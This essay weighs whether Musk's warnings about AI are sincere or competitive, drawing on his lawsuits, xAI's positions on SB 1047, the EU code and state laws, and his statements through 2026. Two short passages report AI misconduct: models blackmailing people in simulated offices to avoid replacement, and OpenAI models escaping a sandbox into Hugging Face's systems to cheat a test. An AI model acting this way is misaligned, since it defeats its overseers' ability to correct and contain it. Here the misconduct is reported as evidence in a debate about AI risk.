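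If Musk thought he had a 5% chance of winning $100 billion for himself, he gave up an expected $5 billion by changing his request. A sincere donor would do that, but a competitor might have too, because a jury would have more sympathy for a man trying to rescue a charity than for the world's richest man asking for more money. OpenAI's business would have lost the same amount either way. The change is therefore good evidence that he did not sue to enrich himself directly, but only weak evidence that he did not sue to damage OpenAI.

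According to OpenAI's court filing, Musk messaged Brockman two days before the trial to ask about a settlement. When Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk replied that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI's lawyers said this showed that he wanted to attack a competitor and the people who run it.

The message shows that he was willing to use the trial to ruin their reputations, but his motive is less clear. Either a competitor or a donor who believed he had been robbed might have written it. Musk did not mention xAI or the market, and he threatened two people rather than their company. He also did not mention AI safety, the cause he says OpenAI betrayed, although one would not expect him to in a short, angry text.

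Musk might well have sued even if he had never founded xAI. He had been complaining for more than three years, he had a personal quarrel with Altman, and he could easily afford the lawyers. His competitive interest is more visible in how he conducted the case. He made xAI a plaintiff, asked for OpenAI's research to be opened to its rivals, and tried to buy the company halfway through. Those choices are hard to explain by concern for a charity alone.

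### Support from people outside xAI

Some people who had nothing to gain from xAI's success agreed with part of Musk's complaint. Their agreement is evidence of how much of it a person could believe without sharing his interests.

Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, filed a brief in December 2024 supporting Musk's request for an injunction. The group argued that OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company would undermine its mission to develop AI safely and for the public's benefit. In an accompanying statement, Geoffrey Hinton said that OpenAI had made promises about safety and enjoyed tax benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it abandon those commitments when they became inconvenient would send a very bad message to other companies.

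Hinton was not an ally of Musk. In March 2025 he called on the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, to expel Musk for the damage he was doing to scientific institutions in the United States. Hinton's opinion of OpenAI's plans cannot have come from loyalty to Musk, and he had left Google by then.

Twelve former OpenAI employees filed another brief in April 2025, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that OpenAI's leaders had used that structure to recruit people like them. Some had left OpenAI over safety concerns. At least one had gone to work for Anthropic, which also competes with OpenAI, and so had a commercial interest.

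All these people objected to OpenAI's plan to take control away from its nonprofit. They did not say in these filings that Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, that he deserved more than $100 billion or that Altman should be removed. A year before the trial, OpenAI then dropped the part of the plan they disliked most. Their support makes it believable that Musk sincerely objected to the conversion in 2024 and early 2025, but it does not extend to everything he demanded in 2026.

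OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding some of the opposition. In 2025 it used the lawsuit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, FLI and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home during dinner. He said OpenAI also wanted his private messages about a California AI safety bill, which had no obvious connection with Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that it was fair to ask who was funding it.

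Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk. FLI had taken money from him, but his gifts were public knowledge, and by 2025 nearly all of its donations came from someone else. OpenAI has produced no public evidence that Musk paid any of the seven to oppose its restructuring.

How much this clears them depends on how thorough the search was. With subpoenas, OpenAI had a much better chance than a journalist of finding secret payments, and it had a strong reason to publicise any it found. But some of the groups resisted the demands, so OpenAI may not have seen everything it asked for. Most likely, these groups criticised OpenAI because they disagreed with it. If so, OpenAI was too quick to attribute their concerns to Musk's competitive interest, and its account of Musk himself deserves some caution for the same reason.

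### Apple, trade secrets and the other suits

Two other lawsuits show how Musk's companies behave towards a rival when the safety of AI is not in question.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas, accusing them of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone. X and xAI argued that this deal strengthened OpenAI and made it harder for other chatbots, including xAI's Grok, to compete.

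The companies dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026, on undisclosed terms. Because they dropped them "with prejudice", they cannot bring those claims again. Judge Mark Pittman left the claims against OpenAI standing, according to Katz (2026) in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. OpenAI made an emergency request to see the settlement terms, arguing that they might undermine the remaining case (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The court refused because it did not consider the settlement relevant to the claims against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

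xAI therefore made peace with the company that sells the phones and kept fighting the one that sells the competing chatbot. This is what a business in its position would be expected to do, since it needs Apple to distribute Grok and does not need OpenAI for anything. But without the terms, nobody outside can tell whether Apple gave xAI something valuable or xAI gave up a weak claim.

In the second suit, filed in September 2025, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI's engineers to obtain xAI's trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had instead pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time.

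xAI's second version concentrated on one engineer, Xuechen Li, and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The company claimed that OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, released in July 2025, because it knew that its own next update "could not compete" on complex reasoning (Stockopedia's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). The court held that asking a job applicant about his past work is routine and does not amount to encouraging him to betray secrets.

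In June 2026 Lin dismissed the suit again, this time without permission to amend it, because xAI still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. She considered only whether xAI's accusations, if true, would amount to a legal claim. She did not examine what Li had actually done, so Li may have taken something even if OpenAI did nothing wrong. heise online's *AI secrets* reported that a separate suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way that month.

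xAI gave notice of an appeal in July. In its opening brief on 24 August, it argued that Lin had misapplied the federal law on trade secrets and improperly discounted supporting allegations from former xAI employees, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

OpenAI described the suit as part of Musk's "ongoing campaign of harassment" and in July asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million of its legal fees. Under federal trade secrets law, a company that wins can recover its fees if the other side sued in bad faith. If OpenAI is relying on that rule, the judge could examine Musk's motives more directly than the Oakland trial did, though only his motives for this lawsuit and not for his warnings.

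The suit looks a little one-sided because Musk also hired from competitors when he founded xAI. That does not necessarily make xAI hypocritical, since hiring people, unlike stealing secrets, is legal, but the judge found little in its complaint beyond the hiring. Apple also sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026, days before OpenAI asked xAI to pay its legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

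These two cases make it easier to believe that competition also played a part in Musk's main lawsuit. In both, his companies asked courts to restrain OpenAI for reasons unrelated to a charity or human survival. In the Apple case they complained of too little competition among chatbots, whereas Musk has often warned that companies are racing too fast. A company can consistently want both a fair market and a slower race, but it would be hard to argue that he sues OpenAI only to make AI safer.

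Musk's two suits on plainly commercial grounds also weaken one version of the accusation, that he needs a noble reason to attack a competitor. He is willing to say when he thinks a rival has damaged his business, and he can sue without talking about the end of humanity.

All three suits name OpenAI. Google and Anthropic also compete with xAI, but Musk rents computing capacity to both. The suits don't fit a plan to hold back every competitor, or a campaign against the most dangerous laboratories, since Google was the company that frightened him in 2015. xAI has a commercial reason to single out OpenAI, which makes the most popular chatbot. But Musk also helped found OpenAI, tried to control it and left with no shares, and his hostility may come as much from that history as from anything xAI stood to gain.

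## Whether he supports rules that bind his own company

If Musk had won his main lawsuit, only OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to pay. An AI law usually applies to every company that makes the same kind of product, including xAI, so backing one is better evidence that he means his warnings than backing a rule that applies only to his rivals.

Musk's position on laws meant to prevent a catastrophe is much better evidence of what he fears than his position on a copyright law. Someone who believes that AI could destroy humanity can still dislike a copyright law, and a company that fights one mainly shows that it wants to avoid a cost, as most companies do.

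### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have applied to any AI model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. That number of operations is almost five times the estimated number used to train GPT-4.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), archived by AGORA, would have required developers to protect a frontier AI model from theft before training it, make sure they could shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how they would test it for "critical harm". Such harm included, for example, helping someone to make a weapon that kills large numbers of people, or to carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million of damage. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable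 risk of such harm. They would also have had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets removed, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

A developer that broke these rules could have faced a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for any later violation, according to the law firm Pillsbury. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, that is up to $10 million and then $30 million. Legislators had softened the bill after industry complaints. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* reports that they removed criminal penalties and a planned new regulator, and barred the state's attorney general from seeking fines until a harm had occurred.

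On 26 August 2024, five days before the legislature's deadline, Musk wrote on X that it was a "tough call" but California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) quotes another post, in which he pointed out that most of xAI's team worked in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too". He also said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years, but his known warnings go back only about half that long.

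Musk's largest competitors, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all opposed the bill, according to The Hill's *Elon Musk comes out in support of California AI legislation*. Anthropic had obtained some of the amendments and was more favourable, but it declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version, Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Musk also had no political reason to do Wiener a favour, since the two had clashed over a California law on what schools may tell parents about their children's gender identity.

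Musk was right that the bill would affect xAI, which had just opened its data centre in Memphis (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). A company running 100,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. At a rental price of $2 an hour per GPU, that would cost about $140 million, so the company would pass both of the bill's limits in a month.

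xAI did soon train a model of this size. The first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's own Grok-3, which came out in February 2025, less than six months after Musk's post. The pause letter had set its limit at a level that xAI was far from reaching, but xAI was about to cross the limit in SB 1047, perhaps before any of its rivals.

The bill might also have required more changes from xAI than from the established laboratories. Wiener argued that it matched voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI and many other companies had already made, and Axios noted that Musk's own AI projects often had fewer safeguards than those of his rivals. If xAI had to do more than its rivals to comply, the bill would have been a poor way for it to profit by raising their costs.

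### Whether SB 1047 protected companies that already had data centres

The bill would have put the same safety duties on xAI as on a newcomer. Each would have had to write a protocol and hire an auditor for every new model above the limits, whatever the age of the data centre that trained it. This counts against the suspicion that xAI, having just finished its data centre, could use the bill to hinder later entrants. Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, also had large data centres long before xAI did. If the bill had protected companies with data centres, Google and OpenAI should have welcomed it.

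A broader version of the reply is that any costly rule favours large companies. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress, quotes one critic who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture". The bill would not have applied to very small companies, because they don't spend $100 million on training a model. Among companies that do, xAI, which had raised $6 billion that May, could have paid for the auditors and lawyers, but Google would have been less affected by the cost.

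SB 1047 could have hurt Meta in particular, because Meta lets anyone download and modify its Llama models. The bill would have kept the original developer responsible for a modified copy unless someone had spent at least $10 million on changing it. Musk's company xAI had also released a model for download in March 2024, so this rule did not clearly favor xAI over Meta.

His support for the safety bill likely benefited him in one way, by making him look more responsible than OpenAI, which opposed the bill and which he had sued again that month. Someone acting only out of self-interest would have valued that, and it took Musk only two posts.

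How much those posts cost xAI depends on how much influence they had. If, for example, the bill would have cost xAI $20 million a year and Musk's support made it one percentage point more likely to become law (both numbers are invented), his support cost xAI an expected $200,000 a year, which is very little for a company that had just raised billions. But the state Senate had already passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, so Musk was supporting a bill that could well become law, whereas he had expected everyone to ignore the pause letter.

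Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, had also worked on the bill through the Center for AI Safety, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The bill has no exemption that would have favored xAI. The blog adds that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of shares in an AI company after opponents called them a conflict of interest. It is more likely that Musk heard the case for the bill from someone he trusted and found it convincing than that Hendrycks wrote it to suit xAI.

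Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 because he thought it was too broad, applying strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. The bill therefore never bound xAI, but Musk couldn't have known that when he supported it in August. His support is still the best evidence of his sincerity since he founded xAI. It would be stronger evidence if he had lobbied for the bill or supported it months earlier, when the industry was working to weaken it.

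### The European code of practice

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. Companies can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is relevant only to the most advanced models.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) confirms. It announced its decision in a post on X on 31 July, which Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes. The company wrote that it "supports AI safety" but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

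xAI accepted less of the code than most of its main rivals. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it, while Meta refused to sign any. But xAI did accept the part that deals with the danger Musk talks about. A company that cared only about avoiding work might have dropped that part first, since smaller developers didn't have to follow it.

Signing the code's safety chapter added little to xAI's obligations, because the Act requires makers of the most advanced models to manage serious risks whether or not they sign. Signing also gives them a simpler way to prove that they have done so, and a company with no interest in safety could have signed for that reason. xAI gained less by refusing the other two chapters than its statement suggests, because the Commission still expects it to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

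xAI's choice is therefore weak evidence that its owner takes catastrophic risk seriously. It is also the choice one would expect from a company that finds copyright rules more expensive than safety rules. Those two explanations are compatible, and the code alone gives no way to separate them.

### Lawsuits against state laws

xAI has been much less accommodating about state laws that deal with data, discrimination and sexual images. Between December 2025 and July 2026 it sued to block laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota.

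California's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires companies to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that the state was also forcing it to speak.

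Sokhansanj's *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) describes the law as "modest on its face" and says it requires only high-level summaries. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI's appeal was still pending that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law.

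This suit is hard to reconcile with Musk's own case against OpenAI. In 2024 he asked a court to make OpenAI open its research to the public, which would have revealed far more than a summary of training data. He could answer that OpenAI had promised openness and xAI had not, but he still wanted more disclosure from a competitor than he would accept from his own company.

A Colorado law passed in 2024 requires developers of AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare to guard against discrimination and disclose certain information. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state AI law (Axios' *Justice Department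 joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)).

The Justice Department argued separately that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department). According to AI Law Wiki (2026), a federal court then paused enforcement, and a compromise bill removed the required bias audits and disclosures and moved the law's start date to January 2027.

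In May 2026 Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban technology that turns photographs of real people into fake nude images. Most laws on such images punish the people who make or share them, but Minnesota's applies to the companies that supply the tools. The law affected xAI more directly than most of its rivals because Grok had a "spicy mode" for explicit content. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

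xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It said it did not dispute the state's interest in stopping people from distributing such images without consent. Its objections, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, were that the law also covered images of people who had consented, defined intimate body parts too broadly, and made no allowance for companies that tried in good faith to prevent abuse. The penalty is $500,000 for each violation, so 1,000 illegal images could cost a company $500 million. That is far more than xAI would have risked under SB 1047 for a first violation involving a $100 million model.

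Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. A federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October 2026 while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). xAI told the court that Grok's image tool had "rigorous protections" against misuse, and it has begun suing users it says evaded them.

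### What the state lawsuits reveal about his fears

None of these three laws is about AI escaping human control or killing large numbers of people, so Musk could sincerely fear those outcomes and still think all three laws are bad. His objection to Minnesota's law is also consistent with his support for SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care", and xAI complains that Minnesota's law would punish a company even if it had taken reasonable care.

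The suits also fit poorly with a plan to raise rivals' costs. If xAI defeats California's disclosure law, OpenAI and Anthropic will no longer have to comply either, and all three companies will save money and keep their secrets.

However, the suits conflict with Musk's stated reason for supporting SB 1047. He wrote that he wanted AI regulation "just as we regulate any product/technology that is a potential risk". Fake nude images of children are a risk to the public in any ordinary sense. Musk may support AI regulation in principle and find fault with each actual law, but after three lawsuits in eight months, his general statements in favour of regulation deserve less weight.

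xAI's free-speech arguments could matter for catastrophic risk as well. If judges accept that a state cannot make a company publish a summary of its training data, companies might use the same argument against having to publish a safety protocol, as SB 1047 would have required. If an AI model is protected expression, governments could find it harder to restrict even a dangerous one. Someone whose main concern was to let governments restrain AI would hesitate to make these arguments. But lawyers usually make every argument that might win, and Musk may never have considered how other companies could use these.

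California and New York have also passed laws on frontier models, according to Pillsbury (2026). These laws are closer in subject to SB 1047 than anything xAI has challenged in these three cases. By not challenging them, xAI has kept to the distinction it made in Europe between safety rules and other rules. This is only weak evidence of support, because a company can dislike a law without thinking it worth a lawsuit.

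### The federal order on testing

The most damaging report about Musk's attitude to regulation concerns an order that President Trump planned to sign on 21 May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments. Under the draft order, companies could volunteer to let federal agencies test their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. The draft ruled out compulsory licensing.

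Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Semafor reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had persuaded the White House to drop the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. After The Washington Post gave a similar account, Musk wrote on X that it was "false", that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign" (Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

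No named witness has described Musk's part in this. Several outlets reported it, but they may have shared some sources, and those sources may have wanted to blame somebody else for an embarrassing cancellation. The reporting on Sacks is more detailed. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning without telling White House staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Sacks feared that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice. His call and Trump's own dislike of regulation could explain the cancellation even if Musk played no part.

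Musk's account and Axios' could both be partly right. If Trump decided early on Thursday and then spoke to Musk before the news came out, the call took place when Axios said it did but did not change his decision. Musk's denial, as Pigman quotes it, does not address Semafor's report that he and others also appealed to economic officials and the vice president's staff.

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary tests. Semafor relied on an unnamed person for OpenAI's position, but Politico reported that OpenAI lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the order. Some technology companies wanted to shorten the review from 90 days to 14. The reports do not name these companies, so it is unclear whether xAI was one of them.

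xAI had already accepted government testing in another form. On 5 May, 16 days before the planned signing, it agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate its models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft on the same day. xAI therefore had no objection to testing as such, though it may have objected to a 90-day wait or to giving intelligence agencies a larger role.

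If Musk did help to stop the order, that would count against his sincerity. The order was voluntary and dealt with a real danger from powerful AI, so someone who feared such systems should have found it easy to support. But it would also count against the idea that he uses safety to slow his rivals. The tests were for the most capable models, and Anthropic's Mythos had prompted them, so if Musk had been looking for a way to delay Anthropic and OpenAI, he would have wanted Trump to sign. The most likely explanation would then be that Musk shared Sacks' dislike of regulation, or feared that the tests would become compulsory for xAI.

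If his denial is true, the episode is much weaker evidence about him. No one has reported that he publicly supported the order, but he could hardly be expected to endorse something he had not read. It would be a little surprising if he had not read it, since leading AI companies had received briefings on the draft and Axios had published details of it that week. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, which shares Musk's stated fears and has no AI models to sell, was campaigning for the government to test models before release, and published a poll in support of this the day after the cancellation.

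On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order that shortened the review to 30 days and kept it voluntary. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) called the order "watered-down" and noted that it required nothing of AI companies. Fortune (2026) found it unclear how much else had changed since May. Because xAI can decline to take part, public support from Musk would now be weak evidence that he accepts limits on his own company.

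### The cases compared

The table separates three explanations because "sincere" and "strategic" do not cover everything xAI has done. A company can fight a rule just to save itself money or trouble, without trying to hurt a rival, and its owner may still be afraid of AI. The table omits Musk's September 2026 support for a slowdown because he was backing a general proposal rather than a particular rule.

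| Rule | Meant to prevent catastrophe? | What Musk or xAI did | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Yes | Musk backed it, though it would have bound xAI | Sincere, moderately |
| EU code, safety chapter (2025) | Yes | xAI signed | Sincere, slightly, because signing cost little |
| EU code, other chapters (2025) | No | xAI refused to sign | Saving costs |
| California's AB 2013 on training data | No | xAI sued | Saving costs and protecting secrets |
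| Colorado's law on discrimination | No | xAI sued | Saving costs |
| Minnesota's ban on fake nude images | No | xAI sued | Saving costs |
| Testing agreement with the Commerce Department (May 2026) | Partly | xAI agreed | None clearly, because it was voluntary and rivals agreed too |
| Trump's draft order on testing (May 2026) | Partly | Unnamed sources say Musk opposed it; he denies this | Saving costs if the reports are true; none if they are false |

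## Whether his warnings follow his position in the race

If competitive interest drives Musk's warnings, they should intensify when xAI falls behind and ease when it catches up. If fear alone drives them, they should intensify after bad news about AI's dangers, wherever xAI stands. Musk backed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, when xAI was behind its main rivals and stood to gain from any general slowdown.

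These predictions are hard to tell apart because a rival's breakthrough often also makes AI seem more dangerous. GPT-4 left Musk's new company further behind in March 2023 and gave people who feared AI another reason to worry. Anthropic's Mythos had the same two effects in 2026. Musk would have spoken up in those weeks whether he was acting strategically or sincerely worried. Better evidence comes from periods when only xAI's position or only the news about AI's dangers changed. In 2025 xAI caught up while worrying news about AI continued, and in the summer of 2026 the news got worse while xAI stayed behind.

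Telling people that AI may kill everyone does not delay a competitor, but asking laboratories to slow down might. Musk's estimate of the danger and his requests to other companies could therefore vary in different ways as his position in the race changes.

### 2023 and 2025

On 1 March 2023, eight days before he incorporated xAI, Musk told Tesla's investors that AI "stresses me out" and that he feared he had helped to accelerate it, as Fortune (2023) reported. Bill Gates, asked on a podcast that week whether strong AI worried him, said there was no threat. Both men had seen the same products, but Gates had co-founded Microsoft, which was winning the race and had just added ChatGPT's technology to its search engine. The contrast is consistent with the idea that interests shape opinions, but Musk had already been worried for a decade. He signed the pause letter later that month, when he had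 no model of his own.

By the middle of 2025 Musk's position was very different, and xAI briefly led the field on one measure. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the major laboratories, combines each model's results into a score called the Intelligence Index. xAI's Grok 4 scored 73 when it came out that July, compared with 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. OpenAI's GPT-5 narrowly overtook it in August. The index mostly measures how well models answer hard questions and write code, so it does not show which company had the best product.

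Musk kept saying that AI was dangerous. In February 2025, the month Grok 3 came out, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of annihilation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the same figure as the top of his range. So he gave one of his highest estimates when xAI was doing unusually well, which is the opposite of what he should have done if his warnings were strategic. At the launch of Grok 4 he was more cheerful, saying that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

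He no longer asked anyone to slow down, though he had new reasons to. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies, including xAI, resorted to blackmail in simulated offices to avoid being replaced. Someone whose requests depended on how dangerous AI was might have repeated the call for a pause, since the models were now much stronger than GPT-4.

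A high estimate of AI's danger can help a company attract investors, because it implies that the technology is powerful. In October 2024 Musk warned that AI could go badly wrong, and predicted at the same event that it would do anything a human can within a year or two. xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion, according to Fortune (2024). This motive would apply whether xAI was ahead or behind, so it could explain why his estimates stayed high. It cannot explain his early warnings, because he had no such company to raise money for at the time.

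### The October 2025 statement

Musk did not sign the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence, and he is not known to have given a reason.

Musk's record looks awkward beside that of people who saw the same two and a half years of AI progress but did not own a leading laboratory. He signed the 2023 pause letter but later stopped asking for restraint. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Steve Wozniak signed both that letter and the stricter 2025 statement. Geoffrey Hinton, who thought in 2023 that a pause made no sense, also signed the 2025 statement.

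Musk may also have had an innocent reason not to sign. A ban with no end date is a much bigger demand than a six-month pause, and he had already said that he didn't expect anyone to agree even to the pause. If he thought a ban would fail, or that China would ignore it, he could fear superintelligence and still refuse to sign. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign either. However, in 2023 Musk had asked for a pause he thought would never happen, just to put his opinion on record. He could have done the same in 2025, but by then the request would have covered his own company's main project.

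### July 2026: behind again

xAI had lost its place near the front by the summer of 2026. "They are obviously currently the leader in AI," Musk wrote of Anthropic on 9 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). He added that no company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's newest. This is his own opinion and not a test result, and Anthropic was by then paying him for computing capacity, so he had some reason to be polite. But owners seldom tell the public that a competitor's product is better than theirs, so he probably meant it.

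Musk proposed something milder than the slowdown a strategist in his position should have called for. In an interview with The Economist published on 23 July, he suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give one another a week or two of early access to new models. The government would act only if a company ignored a problem the others had found. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reports that he wanted this to begin "immediately". Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, notes that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each just published a plan that included independent testing and a US-led body.

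Peer review would suit xAI because the company with the weakest model learns the most from two weeks with its rivals' models and has the least to hide. Musk's plan would also have kept officials away from xAI's own releases. But it would have delayed a rival by only about two weeks at most, which makes it a poor way to catch up.

On 21 July, the day after Musk recorded his interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had done it to cheat on a test. Musk responded to a summary of that week's events by writing "We are in the Singularity", a term for the point at which machines improve too fast for people to follow. He is not known to have asked for a slowdown in the next seven weeks, although he now had both a competitive reason to ask for one and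 a new example of the danger.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in early September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In posts on X quoted by NDTV, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt, because he had heard executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public.

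Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this resignation was unusual because important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

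Musk first attacked Coxon. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that he called the affair a "psy op" (psychological operation) and said the resignation looked "like a setup". Soon afterward, he wrote that he had sounded the alarm about AI for a long time, and he more or less agreed, in Legum's paraphrase, that the chance of human extinction was about one in ten. That is no higher than his earlier estimates, so he had returned to his usual position rather than become more afraid.

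The "psy op" remark is hard to reconcile with a plan to slow competitors. Coxon, a defector from the leading laboratory, had just told hundreds of millions of readers that the company was reckless, and a rival looking for an advantage would have repeated the accusation. Musk may have been protecting a tenant whose rent he wanted, or he may have suspected that somebody was using Coxon to bring in regulation. He may also have posted without thinking, as he often does.

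On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted the leading companies to leave more time between big advances so that safety work could keep up, but he did not ask for a halt (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees and agree on limits to the speed of progress. He warned that within 6 to 12 months AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

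The essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk quoted it on X about an hour later and wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms, and Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That is true of 2025 but overlooks the pause letter, which Musk signed.

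Musk went a little further on a podcast two days later. He said the danger was "very significant at this point". He also said that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, others should believe them, although he had called one of those people part of a psy op the week before.

xAI was as far behind Anthropic in July as in September, as far as anyone outside can tell, so its position does not explain why he changed his mind in between. The sandbox escape does not explain it well either, since he waited seven weeks. What had changed by 12 September was that the leader of the race had offered to slow down. Someone who thinks it pointless to stop alone, as Musk says he does, should join when that happens. So should someone who is behind and hears the leader volunteer to wait for him.

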